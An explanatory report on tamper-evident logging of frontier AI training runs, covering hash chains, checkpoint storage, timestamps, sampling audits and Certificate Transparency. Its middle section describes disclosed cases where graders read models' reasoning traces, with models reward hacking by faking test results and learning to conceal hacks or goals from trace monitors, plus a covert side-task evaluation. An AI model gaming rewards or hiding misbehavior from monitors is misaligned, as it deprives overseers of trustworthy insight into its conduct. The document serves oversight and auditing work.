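# Tamper-evident logging and records retention for frontier AI training runs

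## What a training run records and what tamper-evident means

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. For the most capable models, called frontier models, a run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and ends with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Outsiders see the finished model but not the run. If the developer says that it left certain data out, or that the grader never saw the model's reasoning, outsiders can check this only against records of the run that the developer's own staff and software made.

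Tamper-evident logging means keeping records in a way that makes later changes detectable but does not prevent them. Records retention concerns which records an organization must keep and for how long, and some laws now set such periods for AI developers. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) traces the logging techniques to secure audit log designs from the late 1990s by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey and by Bellare and Yee, and to later work by Crosby and Wallach on making such logs efficient.

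### From plan to release

Frontier developers publish little of this material, so the best example of a full set comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Along with the paper *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). Their larger model has 32 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

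The records start before any of that computation. Marin, another open project for building language models, asks contributors to open an issue in a public tracker describing the planned experiment and predicting its result, as a form of preregistration. The contributor then submits the code with a small test and an estimate of the cost. The full run starts only after a reviewer approves the submission. Marin also asks contributors to update the issue's description with a short summary at the end, so the plan and the outcome are in the same editable text.

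A run that goes on to reinforcement learning leaves roughly this behind:

| Record | Who or what writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and expected result | Staff | Before the run |
| Approval | A reviewer or manager | Before the run, and again before release |
| Code | Staff and AI coding agents | Before and during |
| Configuration file | Staff choose the values; training software saves copies | At the start, then with each checkpoint |
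| Data mix and data order | Staff choose the mix; software works out the order, using a random seed | Before and during pretraining |
| Metrics, such as the error at each step | Training software | Every step |
| Checkpoints | Training software | At set intervals |
| Grader definitions | Staff write the program, or the instructions for a model that judges | Before reinforcement learning, with revisions during it |
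| Sampled outputs and their scores | The model in training and the grader | During reinforcement learning |
| Alerts and staff messages | Software sends the alerts; staff write the rest | Throughout |

Software writes most of this by volume, but people decide what the software writes. The OLMo-core reference page *train.callbacks* documents the recording functions of the program that pretrained Olmo 3. One function saves a configuration file into every checkpoint folder. The file contains the values that the launch script passes to the function, which should be and normally are the settings in force. Another function sends metrics from every step to an outside tracking service. Just before they are sent, custom code can modify, add or remove metrics through a hook in the program. There are ordinary engineering reasons for such a hook, but it also means that a complete, machine-written metrics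 log can differ from what the machine measured even if nobody altered the log afterwards.

Staff notes are the least orderly records, but they are often the only ones that contain the reasons for a decision. Meta published a full logbook of day-to-day training alongside an early large model, as *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B* describes. A metrics file shows that the learning rate fell at a certain step, but a reader needs the logbook or the chat messages to find out why somebody lowered it.

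The records also have to follow branches, because a released model seldom comes from a single continuous run. The Olmo team ran the middle stage of pretraining twice in parallel and merged the two results. It also ran each stage of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, several times with different settings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, each with its own reinforcement learning and reward models, and then training a single model to imitate them. A log of only that last stage would omit the reward models used to train the experts.

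*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes tying six kinds of record to each run: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the hardware, and the run's start and end times with a checksum of its logs. The list has no separate place for graders, sampled outputs or approvals, which is a gap for reinforcement learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) starts from what a checker would need to repeat part of the computation. It defines a training transcript with three parts: the settings (including the random seed and the loss function), the ordered sequence of data batches, and a series of intermediate checkpoints, which are by far the hardest part to keep.

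### The size of a checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they don't lose the run if it crashes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, nearly nine a day. To resume exactly where the job stopped, the software needs both the weights and the optimizer's state. The optimizer is the procedure that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. Adam, the common one, keeps two running averages for every weight.

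Han and colleagues give the sizes. The weights in 16-bit form take 2 bytes per parameter. A more precise 32-bit copy of the weights takes 4 bytes, and Adam's two averages take 4 bytes each, which adds 12. For a model of one trillion parameters:

- weights alone: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- weights with optimizer state: 10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

A thousand such checkpoints take up 2 petabytes without the optimizer state and 14 petabytes with it. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports a similar measured size, 13.8 terabytes for one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. Newer optimizers make checkpoints somewhat smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) notes that Muon, which DeepSeek used for V4, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. If that average also takes 4 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint needs 10 bytes per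 parameter, or about 16 terabytes for the 1.6 trillion parameters of the largest V4 model.

A thousand checkpoints is a realistic number. OLMo-core saves a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps by default, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists published checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 up to step 656,000, the end of the first training stage. At the default interval, a run that long would leave 2,624 checkpoints. With Adam's state included, they would fill about 1.2 petabytes, for a model one-thirtieth the size of the trillion-parameter example.

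Developers delete most checkpoints, and the software often does this automatically. OLMo-core can save temporary checkpoints, which it removes each time it saves a new one. The system that Han and colleagues built discards the copies in fast memory once a full checkpoint is safe in remote storage. A missing checkpoint is therefore no sign of wrongdoing. A developer can also keep only the weights, which saves six-sevenths of the space. An evaluator can still test how the model behaved at that point, but nobody can restart training from the weights alone and expect the same result, since *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lists the optimizer state among the requirements for a successful restart.

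### Hashes, signatures and outside timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The hashes of a thousand checkpoints fit in 32 kilobytes, but they are useful only while the files survive, because no one can examine a checkpoint after the developer has deleted it.

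A hash function works on bytes, so the same weights stored in a different layout give a different hash. For this reason, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, put the fields in a fixed order and round the numbers to eight decimal places before hashing the weights of a small model. They also add a random number to the file before hashing it. The random number prevents an outsider from discovering a secret with few possible values, such as a learning rate, by hashing every candidate and comparing the results. A developer can then publish the hash of a confidential file and reveal the file to an inspector a year later, with no way to substitute a different one in between.

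A digital signature links a file to a person or organization. The signer combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file. The signature doesn't reliably show when the file was signed, because a developer can write a record today, backdate it to last March and sign it with the key it used then.

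Establishing a record's date requires a third party. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, a client sends a file's hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the current time without seeing the file. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that adds a signature and an RFC 3161 timestamp to each record of an AI agent's session. The timestamp proves that the record existed by a certain time. It doesn't show how long before then the record was created, and it isn't evidence that the contents are true.

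### A log of three entries

A log can protect a sequence of records by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Each hash in the example below covers the entry's text and the previous hash. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: run started with code version 118 | none | a41f |
| 2 | 9 March: grader 5 in use; it reads the reasoning trace | a41f | 5b72 |
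| 3 | 16 March: checkpoint at step 40,000 saved | 5b72 | c83d |

Suppose the developer had promised that no grader would read the model's reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working toward an answer. In June an employee changes entry 2 to "it does not read the reasoning trace". The hash of the new text is 19e6, but entry 3 still contains 5b72, the hash of the original text. Anyone who recomputes the hashes in order will find the mismatch.

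The employee can repair the broken link by writing 19e6 into entry 3 in place of 5b72. This gives entry 3 a new hash, 7f04, and every link now fits. Even if a million entries followed the altered one, an ordinary computer could recompute them within seconds or minutes. Signatures on the entries do not help if the employee can use the company's key, because the employee can sign the new versions too. The rewritten log is as consistent as the original, so if the developer holds the only copy, no examination of it will reveal the change.

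One thing has changed that the employee cannot repair alone: the last hash was c83d and is now 7f04. If a regulator, an auditor or a timestamping authority received c83d on 16 March, the rewritten log contradicts it. Because the last hash depends on every entry before it, a deposit of 32 bytes fixes the entire history up to that day and discloses none of it. (Large logs arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets a reader check one entry without recomputing them all.)

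The designers of early secure logs wanted to protect the entries made before an intruder broke into a machine, and they assumed that the machine's owner was honest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a current product, Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but requires trust in Amazon as the operator. Trusting the operator doesn't work when the operator is a party to the dispute, as a developer is when it answers questions about its own training run.

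The timing of deposits also matters. If the developer had waited until 16 March to send out a hash, it could have freely rewritten entry 2 during the week before. Hourly deposits would have given it only an hour to do so.

### Four faults

Records can be wrong in four ways, and a tamper-evident log deals with them very unequally.

*An altered entry* was true when someone wrote it but was changed later. Hash chains are designed to expose this fault, and they do so whenever an outsider received a hash from later in the chain before the alteration. Deleting an entry from the middle counts as alteration because it breaks the next link. Removing entries from the end breaks no link, so only a hash held by an outsider reveals the loss.

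*A backdated entry* carries a date earlier than the day it was written. Suppose an employee writes a safety approval in June and dates it 10 March. Inserting it between entries 2 and 3 would require rewriting entry 3, and the hash deposited on 16 March would expose that change. Adding it at the end would leave the existing entries intact, but the March approval would then follow entries from May, and no hash deposited before June would cover it. The log can therefore reveal an entry backdated to before the last deposit, but not one backdated to a time since that deposit. If a document was never in the log, such as a memo that turns up during an investigation, a checker can say only that nothing proves it existed at the time.

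Shavit suggests using the same property before training starts. The developer would deposit a hash of its settings and data batches when it cannot yet know what weights will result, and so cannot tailor a false account to fit them. Shavit also notes that this is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during the run and that data cannot be hashed beforehand.

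*A false entry* was already wrong when it was written. If entry 2 had falsely stated on 9 March that grader 5 did not read the reasoning trace, the chain would have preserved that statement unchanged. Xu and colleagues say that their own hash-chained training ledger establishes the integrity of records but does not prove that the computation was correct. Similarly, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a matching hash can confirm which checkpoint someone has, but not how the developer trained it. The log does prevent the developer from revising the false entry unnoticed when an email or a former employee contradicts it.

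Detecting a false entry requires comparing it with the computation it describes. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system designed to work even if the trainer wants to forge its records. At every training step, it adds a signed entry to a hash chain, with fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the data. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they give the recorded result. Training a model of 2 billion parameters took up to 1.19 times as long with the system, which is a modest slowdown. However, the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, and a frontier developer with a strong motive might well be able to do so.

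*A missing entry* results when nobody records an event. The chain shows no gap, because the event was never added to it. Regular entries help to a degree. If the software must log every step, it is easy to notice that step 41,000 is absent. But a second run on other machines leaves no trace in the first log, whether or not it has a log of its own.

To address hidden runs, Shavit proposes taking the choice of what to record away from the developer. Firmware on each AI chip would copy the weights in memory at random moments and hash them. It would either store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspector trusts, then wait for an acknowledgment before the chip resumes work. The moments must be random, or the developer could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand. Shavit concedes two weaknesses. An owner with unlimited physical access to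 a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to examine a sample of chips for damage. The firmware also has no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to stay exempt, and a run on those chips could still go unrecorded.

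## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google found departures from their own training rules

A developer can unintentionally make a false statement about its own training if its documentation states a rule that a bug broke in part of the run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed such a case in 2026. All three had meant to keep the model's reasoning trace from the grader during reinforcement learning, but found training in which the grader had received it.

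The rule exists because people and monitoring software read the traces to catch misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from all three companies, calls this a "fragile" opportunity. ("Chain of thought", or CoT, is another name for the reasoning trace.) Suppose a model working on a programming task writes in its trace that it will detect the tests and fake the right answers. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. If the grader reads the trace and lowers the score, the model can recover the score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it in the trace. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* warns that training can produce the second result, though earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes traces less useful to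 monitors.

### Google measures the effect

Google published a direct measurement of this effect in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and, according to Google, not part of any production model.

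During training, the solution characteristics that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution characteristics track the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the traces would then have seen hacking decline slightly when it had grown by about a quarter.

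Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had stopped showing the grader the traces. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

Google analyzed an existing run rather than setting up an experiment, so it must have kept more than the scores and the final weights. To count silent hacks, an analyst needs solutions and their matching traces from both early and late in the run, or checkpoints that can generate new ones. The analyst also needs a record of what the grader could read in each run. The passage doesn't say how long the penalty went unnoticed or how many other runs had the same fault. The statement about production models covers only the run Google analyzed.

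### Two errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April and revised three days later, assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used heavily itself and released to a limited set of customers. According to the update, Anthropic does not train against reasoning traces, "with two exceptions". The first was in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. Some of the examples came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected them could read the traces. The second was a technical error that gave reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task). The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, technology, engineering and mathematics problems.

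The exposure may have been harmless in many of these episodes. If a program only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the trace can't affect the score. But Anthropic says the reward code in some cases included preference models, which are AI models that judge how good a response is. A preference model could well give a lower score to a trace that contains a plan to cheat. The update does not say how much of the 8% involved preference models.

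Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long traces, Mythos Preview's success rate was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models. The rise might be unrelated to the error, since Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models.

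The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it lasted through the development of at least three models. Anthropic's description omits the date of discovery and the shares for the two older models. Anthropic redacted the text directly after the sentence that names them, citing intellectual property. Its technical staff can read the redacted text, and the company says it will show the text to some external reviewers.

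To calculate the 8%, Anthropic needed to know which task environments had run, what their reward code could read, and how many episodes each had contributed. In its routine checks before training, Anthropic examines environments for opportunities to hack the reward and for prompts that don't match it. During training, it uses software to monitor for misbehavior. When Anthropic tested a key component of that software on realistic reward hacks, it reliably caught about 90% of them. As Anthropic describes them, these checks cover task design and model behavior, so neither would detect a problem in an episode where the model behaves perfectly but the reward code reads its trace.

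Anthropic had already reported a separate, smaller error in Opus 4.6, which exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding this error, and that a better process might have protected Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been exposed, but apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid doing so. In that case, even a perfect log would have shown no departure because there was no clear rule.

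### The chance of finding a fault by sampling

Redwood Research estimates that someone who inspected 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If a fraction *p* of episodes has the fault, a randomly chosen episode is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one affected episode is therefore:

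P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is (0.92)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00024, so the sample will almost certainly include at least one. If 0.01% are affected, that chance is (0.9999)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.990, and the sample has about a 1% chance of including one. The table also includes 1.5%, the share that OpenAI reported for one of its models.

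| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

Thirty thousand episodes are too many for a person to read carefully, but a program could search them for text from the trace. A smaller sample can also work if the checker knows where to look. Suppose that 0.01% of all episodes have the fault, all of them in the last 1% of the run. The rate in that part is 1%, so a random sample of 100 episodes from it would have a 63% chance of including an affected one. Redwood Research suggests directing some of the checking at the end of training because those episodes may have an outsized influence on the finished model.

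The formula assumes that the checker recognizes the fault in every episode that contains it. A checker who notices it only half the time would still catch the larger error with 98% probability, because enough of the 100 episodes would contain it. But a checker who doesn't know that the grader must not see the trace will miss the fault however large the sample is, and Redwood Research suspects that poor communication of this kind may have contributed at Anthropic.

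The sample also has to come from all the episodes. Anthropic's larger error was confined to three areas, so a sample of only programming tasks, for example, could not have revealed it. Sampling from all the episodes matters more when the checker is an outsider, such as one of the auditors that developers have agreed to hire under the White House Accord, because a developer that supplies the list of episodes can leave out the faulty environments. That reduces *p* to zero, however many episodes the auditor reads.

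Redwood Research proposes another test, which requires no human judgment about what the reward code can see. The developer takes stored episodes, changes only the reasoning trace, and runs the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the trace is influencing the reward. A developer can do this for thousands of episodes if it has kept them in full, along with a working copy of the grader. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error when it occurred in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, so these estimates are only rough guesses.

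### OpenAI scans its past runs

OpenAI built an automated system to detect when reasoning traces had entered the calculation of rewards and ran it on previous training runs. It found that in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the graders were language models that could read the reasoning traces of the model being trained. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the post in which OpenAI reported this result.

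The news summary *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* reports that the fault affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, multiple GPT-5 Instant models, and mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, but not the newer GPT-5.5. The fault therefore persisted across several releases before the scan found it. OpenAI said it affected 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but Redwood Research could not tell whether this meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it. For the other models, the summary reports only that the share was relatively small.

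A scan can cover every stored episode, so it can find rare faults as easily as common ones. But for the scan to work, OpenAI must have kept, for each past run, either the text that its graders received or the code and settings that assembled that text. A developer cannot scan a run whose records it has deleted, so a clean report covers only the runs whose records survive. A scan can also miss kinds of leak that its designers did not anticipate.

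### How much OpenAI's evidence supports

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the models' traces reveal misbehavior. Its main evidence was that giving the graders access to the traces made no easily measurable difference to the rewards, and that a score for how useful the traces are to a monitor stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had developed the score in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected.

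Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that news of the accident alone would have caused. The measurements would have detected large effects but might have missed small ones. In the comparison of rewards, graders with and without access to the traces agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different instructions. If the two graders without access disagree 3% of the time, which the reviewer considers plausible, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of the scores.

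A 1% effect on 1.5% of the episodes sounds negligible, but a frontier training run is very large. The review supposes a run of ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The affected portion would then be up to:

10¹³ × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

This may be more reinforcement learning than was used in most studies of how quickly such training damages traces. OpenAI knows the run's actual size but treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research calls the size the most important fact missing from the post.

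The review gives an example of damage that OpenAI's published evidence would not reveal. In the example, the model's trace mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score in exactly those cases. That is 15 episodes per million across the whole run (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model might learn never to mention the goal, with no other change in its traces and no change in the overall score. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share the reason. The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying.

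OpenAI addressed the question of scale by describing several experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the traces. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, yet the properties of the traces that OpenAI examined did not change. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, but points out that training might suppress rare admissions of bad goals faster than it changes something like the confidence of the writing. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties like these admissions.

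How convincing all this is depends on what a reader does about missing information, and the review distinguishes three approaches:

- *Assuming the best.* The reader supposes that the missing facts would support OpenAI. The post then looks very reasonable.
- *Ignoring undefended evidence.* The reader gives no weight to claims that come without support and judges the rest, which is close to what the reviewer did. The post looks somewhat worse, because in several places OpenAI says that something is fine on the basis of evidence it doesn't share.
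- *Assuming the worst.* The reader supposes that the authors selected what to report in order to persuade. By this standard the reviewer finds the post "absolutely not convincing".

OpenAI's staff decided which graders to compare, which model to retrain and which experiments to describe in the post. The absence of bad results is informative if they would have reported any they found. But if they would have left bad results out, the post would look the same whether or not the traces had degraded, so it can't show which is true, even if all its measurements are accurate.

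Tamper-evident storage alone does not solve the problem of selective reporting, which alters no files. A hash deposited with an outsider would show only that OpenAI had not altered an evaluation file. It would help more to require staff to log every evaluation before starting it, much as Marin's contributors register their experiments. An auditor could then compare the log with the published post and ask about any evaluations the post left out. Outsiders could also produce some results of their own by re-running logged training, but few have access to the necessary data and computing power.

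Redwood Research also warns against concentrating on this one kind of accident. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a new model can inherit habits of concealment. Training on final answers can also change what a model writes in its reasoning trace. Anthropic describes this kind of inheritance in its own models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of the earliest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even a complete and accurate log of the Mythos Preview run would not show those incentives unless it linked to the earlier models' records.

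### Disclosure without outside pressure

There is a good case for crediting the companies, because they found these faults themselves and disclosed them unprompted, even though this did some harm to their reputations. Anthropic wrote in its update that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft of its post and then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Google published figures showing that its mistake had made a model worse at admitting when it had taken shortcuts. If critics treat every disclosure as a scandal, developers will have less reason to search their old runs.

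The practical harm was also probably small, because Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on reasoning traces. Redwood Research accepts that the incidents are therefore not typical of the company's safety work. But it worries that similar carelessness could be catastrophic with more capable models, especially once AI systems do most of the development and people check less of it.

Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its traces free of this kind of training. It based this on examples in which OpenAI's o3 model openly said it intended to misbehave, and on reports that staff were working hard to protect the traces. The praise may have been right about o3, which is not among the affected models named in the news summary. But even with this evidence, Redwood's specialists did not know about the fault in later models until OpenAI searched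 its own records and chose to publish what it found. When a developer has reported no such fault, outsiders can't tell whether its training was clean or it never checked.

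## Certificate Transparency: a public append-only log in daily use

In 2011, internet users had to trust certificate authorities much as outsiders now have to trust AI developers. A certificate authority issues certificates, the signed files that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Any authority a browser recognized could issue a certificate for any site, and the site's owner had no reliable way to find out.

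In June of that year, intruders broke into the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for sites they did not own. DigiNotar revoked some of them but kept the break-in secret, according to Bits of Freedom (2011), a Dutch digital rights group. It admitted the problem only weeks later, after someone in Iran wrote on a forum about a certificate warning from Gmail. Google's sites were protected by certificate pinning. Cloudflare, a network company that runs some of today's logs, credits pinning with exposing the attack but considers it impractical for the whole web. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reported 531 fraudulent certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had requested Google's site using the false Google certificate. The investigators also found that DigiNotar lacked basic logging.

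A team at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Laurie, Langley and Kasper set out the protocol in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Much of the idea was older. Crosby and Wallach had already dealt with a log whose operator nobody trusts in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). In their design, auditors repeatedly challenge the operator to prove that a given entry is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before. A tree of hashes keeps both proofs short.

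### Two proofs from a tree of eight entries

Suppose a log has eight entries, with hashes A to H. The operator joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so AB is the hash of A and B together. The operator repeats this with the results until one top hash remains.

```
              top
          /         \
     ABCD             EFGH
    /    \           /    \
  AB      CD       EF      GH
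 /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
A    B  C    D   E    F  G    H
```

This is a Merkle tree. A change to any entry changes its hash, the three hashes above it and therefore the top.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a checker has the third entry and a copy of the top hash. The operator sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The checker then works upward:

1. Hash the entry to get C.
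2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD with EFGH and compare the result with the top hash.

If the two match, the entry is in the log at that position. The checker does not need to see the other seven entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the checker saved the top hash when the log had six entries. The tree then had ABCD on its left and EF on its right, so the old top was the hash of ABCD and EF. The operator now sends ABCD, EF and GH. The checker hashes ABCD with EF, which should give the old top. It then hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and hashes ABCD with EFGH, which should give the new top. Both checks use the same ABCD and EF. If the operator had altered the third entry in the meantime, the new log would contain a different ABCD, and nobody could practically find three hashes that pass both checks.

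An inclusion proof in a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a log of about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one hash, and consistency proofs grow just as slowly. In a simple hash chain of the same length, checking an early entry would mean recomputing about a million links.

### Receipts and monitors

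When an authority submits a certificate, the log operator returns a signed receipt, committing to include the certificate in the log. The operator also regularly publishes a signed *tree head*, which contains the number of entries and the top hash. Companies and volunteers run monitors, programs that download all the entries, recompute the top hash and alert site owners to certificates they did not request.

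Authorities have a reason to log their certificates because Chrome rejects any that lack the required receipts. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs receipts from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two of the receipts must come from different operators. Under this policy, DigiNotar's intruders would have had to publish their Google certificate in a log to use it, and Google could have seen it there.

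A receipt is only a signed commitment. Hardenize, a security company, describes how an authority and two log operators could collude to produce a certificate that has valid receipts but never appears in the public logs. Monitors cannot find such a certificate by reading the logs, so someone has to come across the receipt and ask for the matching entry.

### Different logs for different people

Both proofs start from a tree head, and neither shows that everyone has the same one. A dishonest operator could keep two trees and present a *split view*, showing only the victim the tree with a false certificate and showing the site's owner the tree without it. Each tree grows properly and yields valid proofs, so neither the victim nor the owner can detect the deception alone.

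They can discover it together by comparing tree heads. If two heads have different top hashes for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures on them prove the fault. The signatures also prove a fault if the heads cover different numbers of entries and the operator can't supply a consistency proof between them. Website certificate logs have relied on monitors and browser makers for much of this checking. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks the logs' consistency in near real time, with engineers on rotation to investigate any faults.

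Newer transparency systems use witnesses, each of which stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a newer tree head, the witness checks the consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof holds. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to establish that a log is append-only, but detecting a split view takes several.

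If users accept a tree head only when at least 10 of 15 witnesses have signed it, two conflicting heads need 20 signatures between them. At least 5 witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. In general, if the rule requires *N* signatures out of *M*, an operator must corrupt at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses to get two conflicting heads accepted. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but also makes the log easier to halt. With 10 of 15, users would stop accepting new heads if six witnesses went offline together.

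Counting witnesses adds little assurance if they all depend on one organization. Transparency.dev reports 15 purpose-built witness devices with custodians around the world, but says a single Google team's reputation supports them. Other organizations are joining slowly. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists witnesses for testing and staging, with the production witness still under construction. Witnesses also don't check the content of entries, so they will sign a log that contains false ones.

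### Logs that failed

On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The monitor had downloaded 65,569,149 entries and calculated a top hash that didn't match the one in the signed tree head. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how the monitor's developer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. Ayer calculated the correct hash of that entry, flipped its bits one at a time, and found that flipping a single bit produced the hash in the tree. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

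DigiCert could not repair the log. DigiCert would have needed either a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which nobody knows how to construct, or a second tree head for the same number of entries, which would have looked like tampering. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Web users noticed nothing because each certificate also carried receipts from other logs. Seven earlier logs had also failed without affecting web users.

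This is strong evidence that the method detects changes, because a program that DigiCert did not control raised an alarm over a one-bit error among 65 million entries. It also shows that no one can tell from a tree head whether the records differ from it because of damage or deceit.

People who run such a system therefore have to decide how to treat excuses. *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) announced that Chrome would drop a log run by Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, because the log had presented two conflicting trees. Izenpe had used the same signing key for a test log and the real one. *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (Ayer, 2016) argues for removal on the grounds that the system would be worthless if an operator could disown a signed head by attributing it to another log.

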